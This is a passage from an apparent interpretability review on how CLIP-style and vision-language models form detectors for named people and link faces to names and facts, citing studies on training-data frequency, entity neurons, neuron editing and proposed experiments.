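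Drawing a recognisable face seems to take more photos than picking a name from a list. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses a CLIP text encoder. They sorted 400 celebrities and 400 politicians by how many training images each had, and looked for the point where the generated faces began to resemble the real ones. That point was 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians in versions 1.1 and 1.5, and 527 and 369 in version 2.1.

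The exceptions show why a simple image count can mislead. Thandiwe Newton had only 172 images under that name, but the model drew her fairly well, and she had another 12,177 under "Thandie Newton". Cacee Cobb had 706 images, but she was alone in only six, and the model drew her badly. A group photo doesn't show which face belongs to the name. Solo photos may also explain the lower threshold for politicians, who had about twice as many of them. Soccer players often appear among teammates in identical shirts, so a count of their photos could overstate how much the model can learn from them.

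Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared 4,029 concepts across 34 models and five training datasets, and found that performance on a concept rose by about the same amount each time its number of training examples grew tenfold. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds ten points of accuracy, another ten points takes 9,000 more examples. The pattern held when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and in models trained entirely on synthetic pairs. More than two thirds of the concepts hardly appeared in the training data. The concepts came from standard tests of objects, scenes and actions, so the study provides little evidence about named people.

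Frequency is also correlated with other properties. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts how often the names of 215 countries have appeared in a language model's training data by each checkpoint. On logarithmic scales, a country's frequency has a correlation of 0.62 with its area, so a model could often identify the larger of two countries by picking the more frequent name. The researchers therefore also change the frequencies deliberately. Similarly, famous people probably have clearer and more varied photos and more distinctive captions, any of which could help to produce a detector.

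### Competition for units

The layer that Goh and colleagues studied in RN50x4 has about 2,560 neurons, and they estimate that around 4% of them respond mainly to regions of the world. The layer also has to represent emotions, brands, colours and everything else, so it has too few neurons for every recognisable person to have a separate one.

In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) analysed a mathematical model of a network that learns to match altered copies of the same picture. Each picture shows a dog or a cat, sometimes against an irrelevant background such as grass or forest. They proved that if the embedding has too few dimensions, the solution with the smallest weights can keep the easily learned backgrounds and lose the difference between dogs and cats. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards solutions with small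 weights. Adding dimensions solves the problem unless the alterations preserve the background better than the animal. By analogy, a CLIP model with too few dimensions might keep the stadium and the shirt but lose the player's face.

Competition could also explain why a Sparse CLIP coordinate changed from detecting Gosling to detecting Beckham. Frequency alone doesn't easily explain this, because if the training pairs were in random order, as is usual, Beckham's share of them was about the same before and after the change.

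But Sparse CLIP had about 6,800 spare coordinates, which were almost never active on the test images, and it ended up with dedicated features for both Gosling and Beckham. Suppose that, per million pairs, a dedicated feature would lower the total loss by 3 for Gosling and by 4 for Beckham. If only one coordinate were available, Beckham would be the better choice, but with two the model can have both features and lower the loss by 7.

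Any competition was therefore probably local. An unused coordinate may be unavailable in practice because the ReLU blocks its training signal. Training may have formed a Beckham feature most easily by repurposing one that already responded to bearded men. Both this explanation and random drift fit the published history.

### Broad distinctions first

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli study networks that learn the properties of living things. A network first separates animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one item from another. They derive this order exactly for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps such as ReLU. A single layer could compute anything such a network can, but the extra layers change how the network learns.

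A small example shows why the order arises. Suppose ten players share the property "soccer" and each has his own name. We can write this as a table with a column for each player and a row for each property, and split it into independent patterns (its singular vectors). The pattern that all ten players share has a strength of $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3. Each of the nine patterns that distinguish the players has a strength of 1.

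In a two-layer linear network with small, balanced starting weights, the learned strength $u$ of a pattern whose true strength is $s$ changes as

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u)$$

The factor $u$ is there because each layer can learn only through the other, so a pattern that starts near zero grows slowly at first. The time it takes to reach half its true strength is

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

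where $u_0$ is the starting value. If $u_0$ is 0.001, the shared soccer pattern takes 1.2 units of time and the patterns that distinguish the players take 3.5. The network therefore learns that all ten are soccer players well before it learns who is who.

Some people may never get a detector because training ends before the network has learned to recognize them. People who appear rarely in the training data generally contribute weaker patterns, which the network would learn later.

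The theory covers only linear networks that predict fixed properties, while CLIP is non-linear and learns by comparing the examples in a batch. The patterns in the theory are spread over the whole network, so it doesn't predict that a single coordinate will respond first to soccer and then to Messi. It also can't explain a change from one person to another, such as from Gosling to Beckham.

Learning can also run in the opposite direction. Xue and colleagues also studied supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together all examples with the same class label. Their networks learned to separate subclasses early in training but later merged them, so fluffy and non-fluffy dogs ended up with the same representation. The supervised contrastive loss rewards this merging, whereas CLIP's loss penalizes matching one soccer player's image with another player's caption. The result is therefore weak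 evidence against differentiation in CLIP, but it shows that the order of learning depends on what the loss rewards.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test the explanations by adding chosen people to the training data of small Sparse CLIP models, much as Hintersdorf and colleagues did with ordinary CLIP. They could then check whether each model had formed detectors for those people, as well as whether it recognized them.

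| Change | Main explanation tested | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Number of photos per person | Frequency | People with more photos get detectors more often |
| Random player names in soccer captions | Loss | Detectors for individual players disappear |
| Which people share a batch | Loss | Detectors form more often for people who meet others like them |
| Width of the output | Competition | Wider models have more person detectors and fewer takeovers |
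| Number of other soccer players | Differentiation | The soccer feature forms earlier when there are more players |

Verma and colleagues estimate that finding the frequency threshold for a single concept by retraining an image generator could cost about $10 million. A cheaper design would randomly assign 10, 100 or 1,000 photos to each of several hundred little-known people and train one model on all of them. Random assignment would also remove the link between fame and better photos. To study when detectors form, researchers could count each person's appearances up to every checkpoint, as *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* does for countries.

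Changing the names in captions would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of frequency. If each soccer caption names a randomly chosen player, every name and face can appear as often as before, but recognising the player no longer helps to find the right caption. A second experiment would swap the names "Messi" and "Beckham" in all captions halfway through training. The feature is tied to the images if Messi's coordinate keeps responding to his face and starts responding to the text "Beckham", and to the text if it keeps responding to "Messi" and starts responding to Beckham's face.

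*VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports a related experiment in which researchers further trained vision-language models to call shapes by arbitrary names, including random strings, first names such as "Mary" and ordinary words such as "cup". Afterwards, simple classifiers that used the models' internal activity were more accurate, which suggests that learning a name can change how a model represents what it sees. The experiment used shapes and models that were already trained, so it doesn't show how a person detector first forms.

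The models that Goh and colleagues compared differed in size, so if one had a neuron that another lacked, the cause could be either size or chance. With ten runs that differ only in their starting weights, researchers could calculate how often each person gets a detector. If people with 1,000 photos get a detector in nine of the ten runs and people with 100 photos get one in only two, then the number of photos affects how likely a person is to get a detector but doesn't fully determine whether they do.

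As a further control, the tests of width need to compare people whom the narrow and wide models recognise equally well. In Qin and colleagues' small trials, wider outputs also made the non-negative models more accurate, so a wider model might have more person detectors simply because it recognises more people.

Varying the number of other players can separate the two explanations. In the linear example, increasing the number of players from ten to 100 raises the strength of the shared soccer pattern from 3.3 to about 10, but the patterns that distinguish the players stay at 1. The soccer feature should therefore form sooner, and Messi's at about the same time as before. The loss explanation predicts that Messi's detector will also form sooner, because every batch will contain more near misses for his photos.

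## Where do a picture and a name meet in models built on a language model?

Many models that accept pictures start from a trained language model. Developers attach an image encoder, often CLIP's, through an adapter like the one that connected Sparse CLIP to Llama. The language model then processes the adapter's output and the words of a question as one sequence of vectors of the same size.

CLIP has to learn a face and a name together, but a model built on a language model may only need to map Messi's face to a feature that his name already activates, without forming a new shared feature. If so, his photo and his name should activate the same unit, and changing that unit should affect the model's answers about both.

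### Pictures in a frozen language model

The clearest test of this idea uses a language model with frozen weights. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-J, a text-only model with 28 layers, to BEIT, an image encoder trained without text. Only the adapter between them, a single linear projection, learned from captioned pictures. It turns each of a picture's 196 patches into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Any neuron in GPT-J that responds to pictures must therefore have formed during training on text alone.

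GPT-J, rather than the adapter, translates the picture into words. The five word pieces closest to the adapter's vector for each patch matched the picture no better than the word pieces closest to random vectors. Yet the adapter's vectors must contain information about the picture, since GPT-J could caption it.

To find where, they scored the neurons in GPT-J's MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the parts of a transformer layer that process each position in the sequence separately. If $Z_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ at an image patch, and $y_c$ is the model's raw score for the caption word $c$, then

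$$g_{k,c}=Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

The value $g$ is a rough estimate of how far a word's score would fall without a given neuron. If the neuron has an activation of 2, and each extra unit of activation raises the word's score by 0.3, then $g$ is 0.6. Most of the neurons with the highest $g$ were in layers 5 to 10.

A neuron's output weights determine which words it makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14 detects horses in pictures and raises the probability of words such as "horses" and "ponies". Another, in layer 9, does the same for "soccer", "football", "player" and "baseball". But about half of the top-scoring neurons mainly make word fragments, punctuation or other symbols more likely. The search was unlikely to find a Messi neuron, because the adapter learned from captions in which general words had replaced most names.

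Switching off the 6,400 top-scoring neurons for a picture, about 1.4% of the neurons in GPT-J's MLPs, lowered the probability of the caption word by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. With the top 50 neurons off, the caption "a man surfing on a wave" became "a man in a kayak on a lake". With the top 100 off, "a dog with a cat" became "a lion and a zebra". In both cases, the caption lost the specific subject but kept the general topic.

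Schwettmann and colleagues use "multimodal" in another sense, to mean that a neuron responds to a picture and makes a related word more likely in the output. A cross-modal detector for horses would also have to respond to the word "horse" in the input, which these experiments didn't measure.

### Early layers or late ones?

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, looked for similar neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two widely used models that answer questions about pictures. They scored each neuron at the moment when the model is about to write a word $t$:

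$$s_{i,t}=o_i\,(w_i\cdot v_t)$$

Here $o_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last position in the sequence, $w_i$ is its output weights, and $v_t$ is the direction that the model's output layer maps to the word $t$. The top neurons were mostly in the higher layers. For a photo of a church, LLaVA's top three were in layers 31, 34 and 39. The layer 31 neuron promotes "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche".

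The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Schwettmann and colleagues used gradients to score neurons at the image patches, including effects that pass through later layers. Pan and colleagues scored neurons at the position where the model generates the next word, and counted only their direct effect on that word. An early neuron that detects a church and activates a later "church" neuron could score high with the first method and close to zero with the second. The studies also used different models. Given these differences, neither result identifies a single layer where models turn image information into words.

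Pan and colleagues also found that their method picks neurons more consistently than the gradient method. Across five pictures of the same thing, more than 20% of its top 100 neurons were the same in LLaVA, and mostly more than 40% in InstructBLIP. With the gradient method, the overlap was mostly below 10% in LLaVA and below 30% in InstructBLIP. Part of their method's advantage comes from its score, since $w_i\cdot v_t$ is the same for every picture.

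Their interventions are stronger evidence. Adding random noise to the output weights of five neurons removed "leaves" from the caption of a tree, though doing the same to the "tree" neurons produced gibberish. Adding noise to five random neurons left the caption unchanged.

They then adjusted the output weights so that the neurons would favour a different word. This changed LLaVA's caption for one picture from a white cat sleeping in a tree to "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". In another test, they used one photo to change "bird" to "cat". The edited model also called the bird in a second photo a cat, but its caption for a river without birds stayed the same.

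The neurons therefore have a general role in naming birds in pictures. But the edit changes only the neurons' output, not what they detect, so LLaVA might still recognise the bird internally. Asking the edited model in text which animals build nests and lay eggs would show whether it uses the same neurons without a picture.

*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) reports that InstructBLIP keeps its language model frozen during training, while LLaVA updates its own. The "church" neurons in InstructBLIP's language model must therefore have existed before the model was connected to pictures, but those in LLaVA could have changed or formed afterwards.

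### How many neurons respond to both?

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, classified all 352,256 MLP neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B by what activates them. For each neuron, they took the 50 examples that activated it most from a set of 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions, and scaled its activations from 0 to 10. They counted a neuron as responding to the picture in an example if more than four image patches scored above 2, and to the text if more than two word pieces scored above 3. They then labeled each example visual, text, multimodal (both) or unknown (neither).

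A neuron with 45 multimodal examples out of 50 is 90% multimodal. The table shows the share of neurons with more than 80% of their examples of one type, for LLaVA and for a second model, InternVL 2.5.

| Type | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL 2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No type above 80% | 69.2% | 69.5% |

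More than two thirds of the neurons didn't clearly belong to any type. The clearest visual and text neurons were mostly in the early and middle layers, and the clearest multimodal ones were mostly in the later layers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model first processes pictures and text separately and then combines them.

LLaVA's 5.5% amounts to about 19,000 neurons, but this isn't a count of cross-modal detectors. Like the modality score, the classification doesn't check whether a neuron responds to the same concept in images and text. Many of the examples do match, such as a neuron that responds to pictures of doughnuts and the word "doughnuts", but another multimodal neuron responds to both doughnuts and carrots.

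The descriptions also come after the pictures in the sequence, so the activity at the word "doughnuts" can include information from the picture. CLIP doesn't have this problem, because its text encoder never receives the picture. To rule this out in LLaVA, researchers would need to repeat the test with the text alone.

The study's only causal test was on the unknown neurons. Removing the clearest of these, 6.4% of all neurons, lowered accuracy on questions about pictures from 65.6% to 61.3%, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 57.7%. This suggests that the unknown neurons matter less than average, but the test doesn't show what the multimodal neurons do.

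### Neurons for named entities

For pictures to reuse a person's detector, the language model must already have one. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven text-only language models for neurons that act as such detectors, which they call "entity cells". The study doesn't test images.

They looked for one neuron for each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, using prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last word piece of the name, and standardised it using 399 prompts that weren't about a particular entity. If $z$ is the standardised activation, a neuron's score is

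$$S=\frac{(\text{mean of }z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of }z}$$

A neuron with values of 8 and 10 on two prompts has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 81. A neuron with values of 4 and 14 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 5, so it scores 16.2. The score therefore favours neurons that respond strongly whatever the prompt says about the entity.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5. The researchers then tested each neuron by multiplying its activation by a negative number. They called a neuron "trustworthy" if this substantially reduced the model's recall of facts about the neuron's entity without disrupting the model generally. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed, including 26 of the 48 for people (a group that includes figures such as Thor).

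The neuron for Barack Obama is number 10941 in layer 2. Multiplying its activation by −3 reduced a normalised measure of recall about Obama from 1 to 0.123, while the measure for Trump fell only to 0.996. This is a stronger intervention than switching the neuron off, because it reverses the neuron's output. Switching it off might reduce recall about Obama much less.

Yona and colleagues also tried to supply an identity without a name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average activity for entities in general. They then activated one entity's neuron at that position. The start of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next word pieces for 63.3% of the 109 questions it could answer with the real name. With only the average activity, or with another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%. The 63.3% may be optimistic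 because the researchers picked the best of nine activation strengths for each entity.

Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to one neuron, and "Paris" written in several scripts led to another. But some entities share a neuron, such as Troy with Helen of Troy, and Madrid with the soccer club Atlético de Madrid. This may be a side effect of the method, because both names in each pair end in the same word.

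The results were weaker in other model families. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 neurons passed the reliability check, but only five in each model also passed the test of supplying an identity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 75 of the 131 neurons that passed the reliability check also passed the identity test. A model can store many facts about a person without having a single neuron that controls access to them.

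### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Anthropic reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond both to images of an entity and to its name in many languages. These include features for cities and for people such as the chemist Rosalind Franklin. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the best-known example, a combination of neurons that activates for a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers increased its activation, Claude's responses began to focus on the bridge.

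Anthropic found these features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained only on text, so the SAE couldn't have learned the response to pictures from its own training data. This is good evidence that Claude represents the bridge's picture and name partly in the same direction. It doesn't show how much the two representations overlap, because training on text alone doesn't push an SAE to learn features that are active only for pictures.

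*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that when the Golden Gate feature is active, the input usually has nothing to do with the bridge. The feature's response to a photo of the bridge is therefore better evidence if the activation is near the top of the feature's range. The steering result shows that the feature affects what Claude writes. Suppressing the feature while Claude describes a photo of the bridge would test whether Claude also needs it to recognise the bridge.

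These results also don't show when the feature began to respond to pictures. It could have formed from text and begun responding to pictures later, or formed from both together.

### From a face to a name

A language model's knowledge of a person doesn't help with a photo if the model can't identify the face. *VLMs Need Words* reports a small test in which InternVL3.5-14B tried to name several celebrities from four photos each. It got every photo of Obama and Trump right but none of Messi. It answered "Cristiano Ronaldo", another soccer player, for two of the Messi photos, and named an actor and an American football player for the other two. The model almost certainly knows Messi's name, so it seems to lack a reliable connection from his face to that name.

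Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, studied when a model connects a picture to a name. They built a dataset of 15,395 pictures of entities, 63.6% of them celebrities, and tested each model on pictures it could already identify. While a model processed one picture, they replaced its activity at the image positions with the activity another picture had produced at the same layer, then checked which entity the model named.

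If swapping at a given layer changes the answer, the later positions, where the model writes the name, don't yet have all the necessary information from the picture. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, swapping at any layer up to 14 always changed the answer to the new entity. The answer switched back to the original entity when the swap was made at about layer 20. In LLaVA-MORE, a related model, this switch came at about layer 17 with a SigLIP image encoder and about layer 24 with CLIP.

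The identity may be available at the image positions much earlier. In another test, Cohen and colleagues froze the activity at those positions from a chosen layer onwards. This stopped the language model from processing the picture further, but later positions could still use the frozen activity. Even when they froze it from the start, LLaVA-MORE identified almost half of the entities with SigLIP as its image encoder and more than 30% with CLIP. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more layers of processing to do as well. So for some entities, the image encoder and adapter supply enough information to identify them, and the language model only has to turn it into a name.

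*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) also finds early signs of recognition. Simple classifiers that used only the activity at image positions separated entities a model recognised from those it didn't, with average scores of 83% to 85% across four models. They did almost as well at layer 1 as at layer 8. But they predicted only whether the model recognised the entity, not who or what it was, so they may have relied on signs that a picture was easy to recognise.

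### From a face to a fact

If a photo of Messi activated the same features as his name, a model should be able to answer the same questions about him from either. Cohen and colleagues asked each model factual questions, such as who someone's spouse is, about entities it had identified.

| Model | Entities identified | Accuracy with the picture | Accuracy with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% |
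| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% |

When asked about the spouse, parent or child of the person in a picture, the models often gave the pictured person's own name. They had retrieved the name but hadn't used it to look up the fact.

Ashok and colleagues found a larger gap in seven models, which answered 84.7% of questions correctly when the question named the entity and 42.05% when it only referred to a picture. The entities were everyday objects, foods, landmarks and digits, not people. The study also kept only questions that the model had already answered correctly with the name, which favours the named condition. Qwen2-VL's gap was about four points, so a large gap isn't inevitable.

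Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, offer an explanation based on layers. They asked 14 models about entities shown in pictures and asked each model's corresponding language model about the same entities by name. If a model had no separate language model, they tested the same model with names. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. LLaVA-style models lost the most, with one falling from 41% with names to 23% with pictures, while Gemma-3-12B scored 40% both ways and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell only from 30% to 28%.

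They then added noise to the vectors for the name or picture and estimated how much each layer's parts contributed to the answer. For names, the early MLPs at the name's position and later layers at the end of the question both mattered. For pictures, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also used both early MLPs and later layers. The three LLaVA-style models used only the later layers, apparently because the identity of what the picture showed became available only after the early layers that look up facts.

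To test this, the researchers took questions that only the original language model had answered correctly and copied its early MLP outputs for the name into the LLaVA-style models. This corrected 35% of the wrong answers on average, but copying the same outputs to random positions corrected 16%, so choosing suitable positions accounted for less than 20 points of the improvement. Late arrival is probably part of the problem, but there must be other causes.

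A further test used classifiers to identify which of 50 ImageNet classes an image belonged to from the model's activity at the question's words. Accuracy was poor until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA-style models, but high in all layers in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This fits Cohen and colleagues' freezing test if the image positions in a LLaVA-style model contain the identity before the question's words do.

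But early identification isn't enough by itself. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, the entities that LLaVA-MORE could identify from early activity had a slightly larger gap between names and pictures than the rest. Their identities may have been present early, but in a form that the layers for looking up facts couldn't use.

Writing down the name of a pictured entity can help a model answer questions about it. When Venhoff and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step before answering, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on pictured entities rose from 28% to 43%, while its language model's accuracy on named entities rose only from 30% to 35%. Once the model has written "Messi", it can use the same early layers as for any other question about him. Step-by-step prompting didn't help every model. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 19% to 18%.

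### Are entity detectors reused for pictures?

For common things such as horses, a language model can reuse neurons learned from text, as GPT-J did with its weights unchanged. For named entities, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is the best evidence that a picture and a name can activate the same feature, though the model may not have first learned that feature from text. The evidence is less direct for people in the openly available models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses early layers to recall facts about both pictured and named entities, and its language model has entity cells in early layers. However, two inputs can use the same layer without using the same neurons.

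Researchers could test this directly, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B was built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For 190 of Yona and colleagues' 200 entities, including Obama, the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the same as in the original Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers would first check that neuron 10941 in layer 2 still responds to Obama's name after training on images. They would then show the model photos of Obama and other politicians, with no writing in the photos of Obama, and look for a response at every image position. Finally, they would switch the neuron off and ask about Obama's spouse, once with his name and once with his photo.

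If both answers about Obama failed while those about other politicians stayed correct, the model would be using the same detector for his face and his name. If only the answer from his name failed, the model must be using another route to get from his face to the facts about him.

A shared detector could have formed when training connected pictures to an existing text feature, or when it built a new feature for both. Qwen2.5-VL's training on pictures and text used more than four trillion tokens, according to Venhoff and colleagues, which is enough for either. Testing the neuron at checkpoints from that training would show whether it kept its response to Obama's name throughout and gained a response to his face. Gemma-3 learned from pictures and text from the beginning, so it may never have had a text-only detector to reuse.
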